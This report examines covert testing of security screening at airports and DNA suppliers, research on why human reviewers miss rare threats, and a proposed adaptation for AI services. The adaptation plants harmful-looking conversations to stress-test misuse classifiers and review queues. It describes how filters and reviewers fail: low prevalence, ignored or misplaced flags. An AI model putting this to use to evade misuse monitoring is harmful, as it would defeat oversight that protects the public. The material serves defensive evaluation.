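To find out where the screening failed, Inspection designs a separate form for each scenario that records details such as the brand of the machine and whether the officer stopped the X-ray belt to review the bag. Security Operations had its testers record which task went wrong, such as interpreting the X-ray image, and which part of that task.

Testers can observe most of this directly. The next entry was harder because they had to judge what the officer was thinking and choose one of three root causes: the officer did not know what to do, did it incorrectly, or did not consider it important enough. Headquarters testers told GAO that they assigned one of the three by default after ruling out the other two, and a 2017 evaluation by DHS scientists found that testers were unsure what the categories meant. In 2020 TSA switched to a preset list of causes related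 to the procedure under test.

The Federal Protective Service used an even vaguer category, "human factor". GAO found it in the "reason for failure" column for more than 80% of the 488 usable records, and "equipment" for 1%. In several "human factor" cases, the tester's own narrative pointed to faulty equipment, a badly conducted secondary search or some other specific problem. The high percentage is odd, because guards found the item in about half of these tests. Unless GAO counted only the failures, testers must have entered a reason for failure for many tests that the guards passed.

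The recorded cause of a failure influences the remedy. "Human factor" suggests retraining, which won't fix a defective machine. The retraining was also haphazard: after failing to detect a fake bomb, some guards took a course on explosives, some took an unrelated course on searching sensitive areas of the body, and others repeated the entire screening course. Since August 2023, the service's officials have had to approve the guard companies' plans for correcting such failures.

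In testimony to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general described an earlier audit of checked-baggage screening (DHS OIG, 2019). TSA also had no process for identifying why equipment had caused a test failure, and could not independently determine whether its explosive detection machines were working to the correct standard. It had spent $540 million on baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training since 2009, yet the inspector general's tests found no improvement.

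When screening officers make errors, good records can lead to a better remedy than more training, such as making their task easier. In early 2016 Security Operations analysed covert test data and found that X-ray operators repeatedly had trouble judging certain categories of objects in the time they had. TSA then tried a procedure in which passengers take organic materials and electronics larger than a phone out of their bags to make the X-ray image clearer. Detection improved in the trial, and by September 2018 TSA had introduced the procedure nationwide.

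### Making sure that somebody fixes it

TSA was much slower with the weaknesses that Inspection found. From 2015 onwards, Inspection submitted nine of them, including three in checkpoint or baggage screening, to a new agency-wide process for managing vulnerabilities. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. TSA had closed one after two years, but GAO attributed the closure to policy changes by the office concerned. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three had waited four, five and seven months before TSA put an office in charge of them that September.

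TSA officials blamed complex technology and changes of leadership and staff. These are real difficulties, but GAO also found that the process had no deadlines and no rule for handling stalled work. In 2019 TSA gave itself 60 days to name an owner and draw up a plan for each weakness. It also began to review progress every quarter and refer stalled cases to a group that includes the head of the agency.

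Even while cases remained open, Inspection helped other TSA offices introduce interim measures as they worked on permanent ones. According to HSToday, TSA also changed its training in response to 56 of the 62 potential risks it identified through covert tests and reports on new threats between May 2015 and June 2019. That is a considerable effort, but we can't tell from the number of revised courses whether officers went on to find more items.

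Only another covert test can show whether a fix works. In some cases, Inspection retested a solution after TSA had closed the case, whereas the 2019 bill would have required a retest within 180 days of every completed fix. Retesting before closing the case would be better still, because the case would stay open if the fix didn't work. The retest also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a fix has cut the miss rate from 50% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 58 attempts before the fix and 58 after it. With ten attempts in each round, they usually couldn't distinguish a real improvement of that size from luck.

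### Stress tests of DNA suppliers

A covert test of a DNA supplier needs a convincing customer as well as a suitable sequence. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit partnership, planned a series of such tests for 2024 and 2025 and set out the design in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. EBRC would first consult suppliers, law enforcement agencies and biosecurity experts. A team of biologists would then create sequences with different levels of risk, invent customers with different attributes, and submit the orders through the suppliers' normal channels. The results would go into an anonymised report.

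A covert test can reveal much more if it varies both the sequence and the customer. If a supplier sends a risky sequence to a well-documented laboratory but refuses it to a customer with no credible purpose, its sequence and customer checks are probably both working. If it ships to both without asking questions, the sequence check may have missed the order, or staff may have cleared it too readily. Kevin Esvelt's test of 38 suppliers found a high miss rate but was not designed to distinguish between these two failures. Including orders for harmless sequences would also let testers estimate the false alarm rate.

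Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, notes that grading a supplier on an announced set of sequences doesn't test its follow-up with customers or its reports to the police, and that an audit depends on the supplier's own records. EBRC's covert approach is difficult to set up, however, because the fake customers need payment methods, delivery addresses and supposed businesses, as Mackelprang mentions. A supplier that does its job well may report the fake customer to the FBI, so the testers need assurances from the FBI beforehand, both to protect the participants and to avoid wasting agents' time. It is also unclear what should count as passing the reporting stage, because suppliers interpret very differently which orders they should report. Suppliers who took part in the consultation knew that tests were coming, though not which orders would be tests,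 so some may have been more careful than usual while they expected them.

In June 2025 Mackelprang wrote that the tests were under way and that early results would be available soon. No results appear to be public. EBRC's project page still describes the tests in the future tense, and an update from Sentinel Bio, which supports them, doesn't mention any results. That update, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), repeats a 2030 goal that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests. A supplier could meet that standard and still accept a poor explanation from the customer, so the goal covers less than an end-to-end test does.

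Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Anonymising the results helps, but it prevents a university from choosing its supplier by test performance. A regulator that sees the suppliers' names could ease this conflict. A bipartisan Senate bill would create a system for assessing suppliers that includes audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

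### Adapting the procedure to an AI service

An AI company could follow the same steps with some changes. This suggestion extrapolates from airports and DNA suppliers and does not describe any AI company's actual practice.

The company would base its scenarios on the misuse it has already found on its service and on expert judgement about which kinds would do the most damage. For each scenario, it would write down what counts as a stop and how quickly it must happen, such as a reviewer suspending the account within 24 hours. It would also decide in advance how to treat a planted conversation that an outage cuts short or that a reviewer recognises as a test.

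The planted requests must look dangerous to the filter but be harmless if the model answers them. A request about a fictional substance might meet both conditions. TSA's imitation explosives solve a similar problem and have a similar weakness. If an imitation doesn't resemble the real thing closely enough, a detector may correctly ignore it, and the testers will wrongly record a miss. The company should therefore first run the planted requests through an isolated copy of its classifiers and keep only those that score about as high as known harmful requests of the same kind.

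Instead of airports, a company testing an online service should randomly select times, languages, products and review teams, because a night shift in one language may perform very differently from a day shift in another. The planted accounts need an ordinary age and history. A batch of new accounts that all use similar phrases would be as easy to recognise as TSA's reused bag. Reviewers should know that covert tests are part of the job but not when they happen, and only a few people outside the review team should have the list of planted accounts.

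One of those people has to be on duty during every test, with the authority to stop it. If a reviewer decides to report a planted user to the police, the duty officer should intercept the report just before it leaves the company and record a success. This protects the police from a false emergency but leaves the handover to them untested. The company could test that separately with a police contact who has agreed to take part. If nobody flags a planted conversation by a set end point, such as a fixed number of days, the testers should record a miss and close the account.

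The cause of a miss can be easier to find in an AI service's logs than at a checkpoint. For every planted conversation, the company can record whether the model refused, what score each classifier gave, when the case entered the queue, whether a reviewer opened it, and what the reviewer decided. If a case expired unread, the company needs more reviewers or a shorter queue, and retraining reviewers would not help.

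Planted cases also create problems for the people who use and run the service. In the earlier example, a classifier flags about 5,010 of a million conversations, and 9.5 of those are harmful. If the company plants 300 harmful-looking conversations and the classifier flags 95% of them, reviewers get 285 extra cases. Their workload rises by less than 6%, but they now see about 30 planted threats for every real one, which may change how vigilant they are. To plant no more threats than occur naturally, the company would have to spread the 300 cases over about 30 million conversations.

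Even a small increase in workload can delay the response to a real emergency, so the company should pause the test whenever the queue is unusually long. It should also remove planted conversations from the data it uses to train classifiers and set thresholds. Otherwise, the test could cause the filter to flag more innocent users. Reviewers may find a planted threat as upsetting as a real one, so the company should tell them afterwards that it was staged. A single miss is weak evidence against a reviewer. American law is stricter for airport officers, who must complete remedial training before returning to a screening task if they fail a test of it.

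Each fix needs an owner and a deadline, as at an airport. Software fixes can be much faster than changes to airport equipment, and engineers will usefully check them by replaying the conversations that got through. But if the engineers used those conversations to design the fix, a good result may show only that the filter now catches those conversations. The retest needs new conversations, written for the same scenario by someone who hasn't seen the fix.

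## Allowing for rare targets when people do the checking

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Planted threats can therefore change how vigilant reviewers are, and a test in which threats are common can give a lower miss rate than the same reviewers have in their everyday work.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had untrained volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Each volunteer had to judge about 2,000 images at the low prevalence, which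 yields no more than a few dozen targets, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016).

Radiologists do not have time to read thousands of extra images, so Wolfe's group ran the experiment during their normal work. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them showing a cancer, into the workload of a hospital's screening service. A news summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, adds that the researchers spread the cases over nine months, and that six radiologists later read all 100 in a session. Half the cases in that session had cancer, while in the clinic the planted cases barely changed the normal rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. In the clinic the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, more than twice the share they missed in the session,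 and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

This study comes close to a covert test. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they presumably couldn't tell which cases the researchers had planted. It also improves on most covert tests by including harmless planted cases, which let the researchers measure a false alarm rate. However, the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. During the session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful. Wolfe notes that radiologists miss an estimated 20–30% of cancers in ordinary screening, and suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of these errors.

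Newly trained airport screeners show the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how they searched five sets of bag X-rays for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although by then they had also had more practice.

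All these studies varied how often a target of any kind appeared, but the frequency of each kind seems to matter too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A guard who finds pepper spray every day may therefore still be bad at finding a bomb. Part of the gap may be due to unfamiliarity, because the players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

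### Demanding more evidence and stopping sooner

The leading explanation, which Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010, involves two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, which corresponds to the criterion, c. The other is how long the person searches before deciding that no target is there. When targets are rare, people need more evidence and stop looking sooner. A screener can miss a gun either by looking at it and dismissing it, or by moving on to the next bag before looking at the part of the image that shows it.

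Eye tracking can separate these two kinds of miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets in the ordinary condition. In about 18% of the displays that had a target, they never looked at it, and in about 14% they looked at it but didn't report it.

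A change in the criterion alone can produce misses on the scale Wolfe found. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2.5 judges 10,000 cases, 100 of them threats. With c at 0, the reviewer misses about 11% of the threats and flags about 11% of the harmless cases. If c rises to 0.72 and d' stays the same, misses rise to 30% and false alarms fall to about 2%.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed, of 100 | 11 | 30 |
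| Harmless cases flagged, of 9,900 | 1,046 | 242 |
| Share of flagged cases that are threats | 8% | 22% |

The higher criterion costs 19 more misses and saves about 800 false alarms. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad and a share p of cases are threats, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d'

A reviewer who wanted to make as few errors as possible would set k to 1, treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At a prevalence of 1%, that gives a c of 1.84 and a miss rate of 72%. The best c is 0.72 if a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0 if it is 99 times as bad. Raising the criterion when threats are rare can therefore be rational. It becomes a problem when the reviewer implicitly uses a lower k than the operator, which is probably the case if a miss means a bomb on an aircraft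 and a false alarm means opening a suitcase.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four displays, they asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

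Mind wandering can't easily explain why people stop sooner, though. People took longer to answer "absent" when their minds were wandering, whereas people searching for rare targets generally answer "absent" faster. The researchers also could not control whose mind wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, might have caused both the wandering and the misses. The cause matters to operators because shorter shifts and more varied work ought to reduce mind wandering but wouldn't necessarily change how much evidence a reviewer demands.

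### What 29 publications show together

The largest synthesis of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). The meta-analysis reports the size of each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of people's scores.

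For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The minus sign means that people demanded more evidence at the low prevalence. This is a very large effect by the standards of psychology, but g measures it relative to the spread between people, so it doesn't mean that c itself rose by 1.80. The effect also varied considerably between studies. Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a g anywhere from −3.50 to −0.10, so the direction of the shift is much more predictable than its size. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably, which makes the many experiments on students more useful.

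For d', g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change. This result may be slightly too reassuring. If d' rises with reluctance to flag, as it did for Sterchi and colleagues' baggage screeners, it should have risen when targets were rare. Since it did not, ability may really have fallen. In the worked example, d' is 2.5 in both columns, but d_a, the measure Sterchi and colleagues prefer, falls from 2.4 to 1.9 when s is set to 0.5.

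The shift in criterion was larger in studies where people learned after every image whether they had been right (difference in g of 0.97, interval 0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was no target, which strengthens the expectation that there won't be one next time. The meta-analysis alone provides modest evidence for this, because the studies it compares may have differed in other ways, and this is one of only two significant results among 24 such analyses, where chance alone would produce about one. The evidence on summaries at the end of a block of images is weaker still, because all six estimates come from a single publication.

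The less precise studies also reported larger shifts, a sign of small-study bias, which can arise when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely cause. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data. The true average shift could well be smaller than 1.80, but it is unlikely to be zero.

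For a tester, the biggest gap in the evidence is at very low prevalence. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, and the meta-analysis excluded anything below 1%, whereas only one in 527 cases in the earlier review queue example was harmful. Caruso and colleagues found that, within the range they studied, the shift grew roughly in a straight line with the difference in prevalence, measured in percentage points. If that line continued, a drop from 1% to 0.1% would hardly matter, because it is less than one percentage point. But under the formula for the best criterion, with a d' of 2.5, the same drop raises the best c by 0.92, which is more than the whole shift in the worked example. Mitroff and Biggs's game suggests that people get much worse below 1%, but it varied the frequency of individual items, not of threats as a whole.

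### From X-ray images to conversations

Almost all of these experiments used images, but a reviewer of flagged conversations reads text and decides whether it counts as misuse. In some tasks of that kind, rarity has the opposite effect and makes people more likely to flag an item.

In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues had people sort items, one at a time, into categories with no sharp boundary between them, without telling them whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they would previously have left out. Levari's team called this prevalence-induced concept change. In one experiment the items were research proposals, and as unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. As threats became rarer, a reviewer who reacted this way would flag more conversations, and so would miss fewer threats but raise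 more false alarms.

Whether people stretch or narrow a rare category appears to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe later sorting experiments in which people stretched the rare category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Wolfe found a similar result with pictures of skin lesions, although the stretching was slight. When people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. One plausible reason is that people who hear nothing after a long run of "no" answers start to wonder whether they are overlooking something.

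Two tasks closer to real work gave intermediate results. Volunteers watching for road hazards, and both novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells, needed more evidence to flag a target when targets were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, rarity made them neither more nor less willing to flag one.

The results without feedback probably fit a reviewer of conversations best, because a reviewer who clears a dangerous conversation will usually never find out. These results suggest that rarity changes the reviewer's criterion little, or makes the reviewer slightly too ready to flag. But reviewers may get some feedback, and it may be mainly about false alarms, because users who wrongly lose their accounts can appeal. That would give reviewers a reason to flag less.

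Conversation length matters too. Judging one ambiguous message resembles the sorting tasks, but finding two alarming lines in a conversation of 400 messages is a search, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing may stop reading too early. Prevalence also depends on what the software has already removed. In the earlier example, adding a second, fully independent model left 34 conversations, 9 of them harmful. With about one in four conversations harmful, the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker than in a queue with one threat in 527 cases.

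The image experiments don't settle how trained reviewers judge real conversations when threats make up well under 1% of the queue. An AI company could find out by copying the radiologist study. It would plant 50 harmful and 50 harmless conversations in the normal queue over several months, then have the same reviewers judge all 100 in one session. Comparing miss rates and false alarm rates in the two settings would show whether the reviewers' criterion had moved, and in which direction. For a precise answer, several reviewers would have to judge each planted conversation, because with only one reading of each, a 30% miss rate on 50 threats has a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 44%.

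### What the remedies achieve

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists seven that Wolfe's group tried, such as making people respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, by giving them bursts of frequent targets.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 images of bags, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. At intervals Wolfe's group inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on those. The volunteers then missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also raised more false alarms, and d' stayed about the same, so the bursts had mostly changed their criterion. In later studies of airport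 screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, bursts also improved d'. Bursts add work, here 400 images for every 1,000, and their benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by mixing extra targets, which they called catch trials, into the whole task. They compared this with double reading, the standard practice in breast screening in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. With catch trials, one person read each image and used the time saved to do catch trials with feedback, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the catch trials because radiologists would have to know too.

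The volunteers found more targets with catch trials than with double reading. But when the targets looked like real tumours, the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d' was no better. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so Chen and Howe could have overlooked a modest benefit, but they still advised against a clinical trial. The evidence on double reading is mixed. Chen and Howe report that the second reader in Wolfe's experiments tended to miss the same targets as the first, but a later experiment with mammograms by Kunar's group found that double reading reduced misses.

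Becker and colleagues had better results with probe trials, which are extra displays that always contain a target and are scattered among the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. Fifty probes with feedback, spread among 250 real displays, raised the hit rate on the real displays about as much as a single burst did. In the eye-tracking experiment, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. The students looked sooner at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes, but they did not inspect more items before giving up.

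This suggests that probes teach people what to look for. In a further experiment, 160 students searched for two letters, T and O. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more their hit rate for it improved, and it did not improve for a letter that never appeared in them. Probes for a filter that faces many kinds of threat would therefore have to cover all of them. False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout, but an L is hard to mistake for a T if you look closely. Chen and Howe's results suggest that false alarms would rise in a task with more ambiguous targets.

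False feedback has the same weakness. Kunar and colleagues had volunteers search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, they told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than those who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and d' did not change. When the researchers told another group that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average, false alarms rose and misses did not reliably fall. An operator would also have to keep lying to its staff, who would probably stop believing its figures.

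Appealing to people's motivation is less burdensome. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers find letters but not cancers. In another experiment with 40 volunteers, those who first read a passage about the dangers of a wrong diagnosis missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. This is the most attractive result for an ambiguous task, but it comes from one small experiment with untrained people, and professional screeners already know that their work matters.

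Rewarding people for finding rare targets helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) offered more points for finding the rarer of several targets. People missed fewer of the rare ones than when all targets earned the same, but the low-prevalence effect did not disappear. The paper also cites two earlier studies that contradict the idea that rewards restore detection of rare targets. An operator that paid reviewers for each threat they found would also have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise the payments would mostly encourage reviewers to flag more.

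An operator could also choose people who search well. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five quick measures, including visual memory and introversion, explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The best single predictor was performance on a search task in which half the displays had a target, with a correlation of 0.67. A short test with frequent targets can therefore help rank candidates, though it would underestimate their miss rate at work.

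### When the tests themselves make threats less rare

Covert tests can unintentionally act as probe trials. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, 38 of the 81 students had probes without feedback, which they could not distinguish from real displays. These probes were in effect covert tests, and they raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. The students became better at finding the letter that appeared in most of the probes, even without feedback. Across both groups, the hit rate for that letter on real displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The students without feedback did not improve at finding the other letter.

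Running many covert tests close together could therefore make a filter look better than it is. In the earlier example, a company planted 300 harmful conversations and its classifier passed 285 of them on to reviewers. That raises the share of threats in the queue from one in 527 to one in 18. If this lowered the reviewers' criterion from 0.72 to 0, with a d' of 2.5, they would miss 11% of the planted threats that reached them. After the test, as threats became rare again, they might go back to missing 30%. The miss rate measured in the test would then be about a third of the normal one.

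Repeating one scenario makes the problem worse, because reviewers learn to look for that scenario. Immediate feedback probably does too, since reviewers learn that threats are more common than they seemed each time they hear that they missed one. A company can wait until the end of a round to tell reviewers which cases it planted, although anyone upset by a planted threat would then wait longer to learn that it was staged. It can also spread the planted cases out, as Wolfe's group did over nine months, and publish the number of planted threats per 1,000 cases along with the miss rate.

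If an operator plants threats permanently, as airports do with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, screeners always work at the higher prevalence. The measured miss rate is then a fair estimate for real threats that resemble the planted ones, as long as the planting continues at the same rate.

With text, the bias could even go in the opposite direction. If reviewers count more things as threats when threats are rare, a dense run of tests would make them count fewer, and they would miss more during the test than they normally do. A company can check for either bias by testing at two densities with the same mix of scenarios, for example one planted threat per 1,000 cases in some weeks and 20 per 1,000 in others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between miss rates of 11% and 30%, it needs about 70 planted threats at each density,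 which means reviewing about 70,000 cases at the lower one.

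## Checking how reviewers use automated flags

Most people in the experiments on rare targets searched without help, but a reviewer in a layered misuse filter usually sees a software flag next to the case. The flag can counteract the low-prevalence effect because it marks the case as worth a longer look. It can also cause the reviewer to miss misuse they would have caught without it.

Psychologists use two rates to describe how people respond to flags. Compliance is how often a reviewer treats a flagged case as a threat, and reliance is how often a reviewer treats an unflagged case as harmless. Both rates should be high only if the software is usually right. When reviewers dismiss correct flags because they have seen so many false ones, psychologists call it a cry-wolf effect. Clearing a threat because no flag appeared is an omission error. A flag can also be a miscue, which marks something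 harmless in a case that contains a real threat elsewhere. The reviewer may check the marked spot, find nothing wrong and clear the whole case.

### Planting a case for each error

An overall miss rate combines these errors, although they need different remedies. Testers can separate them by planting cases that the software handles differently.

| Error | Planted case | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
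| Ignoring correct flags | A threat with a flag in the right place | Reviewers clear many of these cases, and more of them when false flags are common |
| Trusting the absence of a flag | A threat with no flag | Reviewers miss it more often than with the software switched off |
| Looking only where the flag points | A threat with a flag on something harmless elsewhere in the case | Reviewers miss it more often than with the software switched off |

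The test needs a comparison with the software off, because threats that software overlooks may also be hard for people to spot. If reviewers miss 60% of unflagged threats, they may be trusting the software too much, or they might have missed 60% without it. Different reviewers should judge the two versions of a case, since anyone who has seen it once may recognise it.

During the trial run on an isolated copy of the software, testers can find out which flag each planted case will get. An airport screener sees every bag, flagged or not, but a reviewer at an AI service may never see an unflagged conversation. In that case, the error is the classifier's and not the reviewer's. To test the reviewer on such a conversation, the company would have to add it to the queue another way, such as through a user report.

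Reviewers should also have to say what they found. In the 2025 study, one of the Swiss experiments described below, screeners had to click on the suspicious object before they could reject a bag. Without a rule like that, a reviewer who escalates a conversation because the software marked a harmless passage would get credit for catching a threat they never noticed.

### Ignoring flags that are right

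The best evidence on working reviewers comes from Swiss experiments with airport screeners. The explosives detection software draws a red frame around any suspicious area of the X-ray image, and the screener decides whether the alarm is right.

In a 2020 experiment, 122 screeners worked with simulated software of varying quality. When the software had a false alarm rate of 20% and a positive predictive value of 0.3 (seven in ten alarms were false), the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. They followed alarms less often when a smaller share of them was correct, which is decent evidence that the false alarms were part of the reason they ignored true ones.

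In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) gave 100 screeners a harder task. Guns, knives and bombs were inside laptops and other electrical devices, which some screeners saw alone in a tray and others in a packed bag. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so 26% of its flags were right. Screeners dismissed 42% of the correct flags when the device was in a tray and 54% when it was in a bag. They accepted far fewer of the false flags (13% and 8%, respectively), so they were not dismissing flags blindly.

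Across all bombs, flagged or not, these screeners found about 54% of those in trays and 39% of those in bags. The software alone flagged 75%. It still helped with trays, where a group of screeners without it found fewer bombs. No group searched packed bags without the software, so its benefit there is unknown.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of the flag. If screeners kept finding the same share of unflagged bombs, about 85% of the bombs in trays and 80% of those in bags would get a closer check. The roughly 9% of harmless bags that the software flags would also need a secondary search. An AI company could copy this rule by requiring a second person to read any flagged conversation in full before anyone dismisses it. This would be practical only for a narrow class of flags, because in the earlier example more than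 500 flagged conversations were harmless for each harmful one.

People may dismiss correct flags for reasons other than a history of false alarms. Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a Swedish study of breast screening at the Karolinska Institute. Women were called back in 57.2% of cases when two radiologists flagged the examination, but in 38.6% when one radiologist and the software flagged it. Yet 22% of the software's flags were right, compared with 3.4% of the radiologists'. The two groups of examinations may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that clinicians discount a flag partly because it comes from software. A covert test could check for this by planting the same threat twice, once flagged by the software and once by a colleague.

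### When no flag appears

In the 2022 experiment, screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to screeners relying too much on the software. That is plausible, but each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, and bombs inside electronic devices are hard to see in any case.

Experiments with mammograms allow a better comparison. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that may show disease. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had 24 untrained volunteers each examine 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a cancer. The software put a box around 60% of the cancers, put the box somewhere else for 20%, and showed no box for the other 20%. A separate group had searched without the software, also with cancers in 2% of the mammograms.

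| Prompt from the software | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| No box | 25.8% |
| Separate group without software | 10.2% |

Correct prompts roughly halved the misses, and a missing prompt more than doubled them. The rise from 10.2% to 14.8% with misplaced prompts is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Fatigue may also have added to the misses of the volunteers with software, who worked through five sessions of 1,000 images, while those without it worked through one.

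The net effect depends on how often the software is right. If it marks a share a of threats correctly and a share b in the wrong place, the overall miss rate is

overall miss rate = a × m(correct) + b × m(misplaced) + (1 − a − b) × m(absent)

where each m is the miss rate for that kind of prompt. For these volunteers, it comes to 0.6 × 5.6% + 0.2 × 14.8% + 0.2 × 25.8%, or 11.5%. The software therefore brought no benefit overall, although it helped with most of the cancers. If it had marked 80% of the cancers correctly and the remaining errors had split evenly, the same three miss rates would give 8.5%, which is better than searching unaided.

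People do not always miss more cancers when the software fails to prompt them. In two further experiments, Kunar and colleagues mixed benign masses with the cancers. At low prevalence, volunteers without software missed 20.0% of the cancers. With software, they missed 3.0% after a correct prompt, 24.4% after a misplaced one and 16.3% when there was no prompt. But false alarms also rose. Volunteers without software flagged 13% of the harmless images, while those with software flagged 32% of the harmless images that had no prompt and 47% of those that had one. The volunteers with software probably missed fewer unprompted cancers because they were flagging more images overall.

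How the software presents an unflagged case also matters. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with a written message beside the mammogram. The 152 volunteers each searched 300 images, a tenth of which contained cancer. Some saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software found nothing. The second group missed more cancers, and the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. An operator should therefore hesitate before putting a green "low risk" label on conversations its classifier has not flagged.

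### Looking only where the flag points

Software that detects explosives can draw a red frame around a harmless object in a bag that contains a knife. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, examined what screeners do in such cases. They tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 images, which included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The software flagged 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and raised 32 incorrect alarms, a false alarm rate of 7%.

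Each group saw 32 incorrect alarms, but their placement differed. One group saw them all on harmless bags. Another saw only miscues, half on bags with a gun and half on bags with a knife. A third saw 16 of each type. Knife detection was about eight percentage points lower in both groups that saw miscues than in the group that saw none. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was smaller and less consistent. Detection of bombs stayed between 90% and 93% in all three groups.

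The eight-point difference may understate the effect of a miscue, because only half of the knife images had one, even in the group with only miscues. If the whole difference came from those images, a miscue raised the miss rate by about 16 points. The effect may also be larger at a real checkpoint, because Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when threats are rarer. A quarter of the images in the experiment contained a threat, compared with 2–4% at airports, including the artificial threats that operators add. But the experiment had no group without software, so it compares one type of software error with another and cannot show whether screeners would have found more knives unaided.

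A wrong cue seems to do more harm when the software is usually right. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. One group saw no cues. A second group saw a red circle around the T in 75% of the displays that had one, and a third group saw it there in only 25%. In the remaining displays with a T, the circle surrounded an L.

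Without cues, people found 63% of the targets. When a usually reliable cue circled the wrong place, they found only 42%, but when a usually unreliable cue did, they found 62%. People had evidently learned how far to trust each cue, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. The reliable cue still raised the overall hit rate to 78%. An operator should therefore repeat the miscue test after improving its software, because misses will probably become rarer overall but more likely when the software marks the wrong place.

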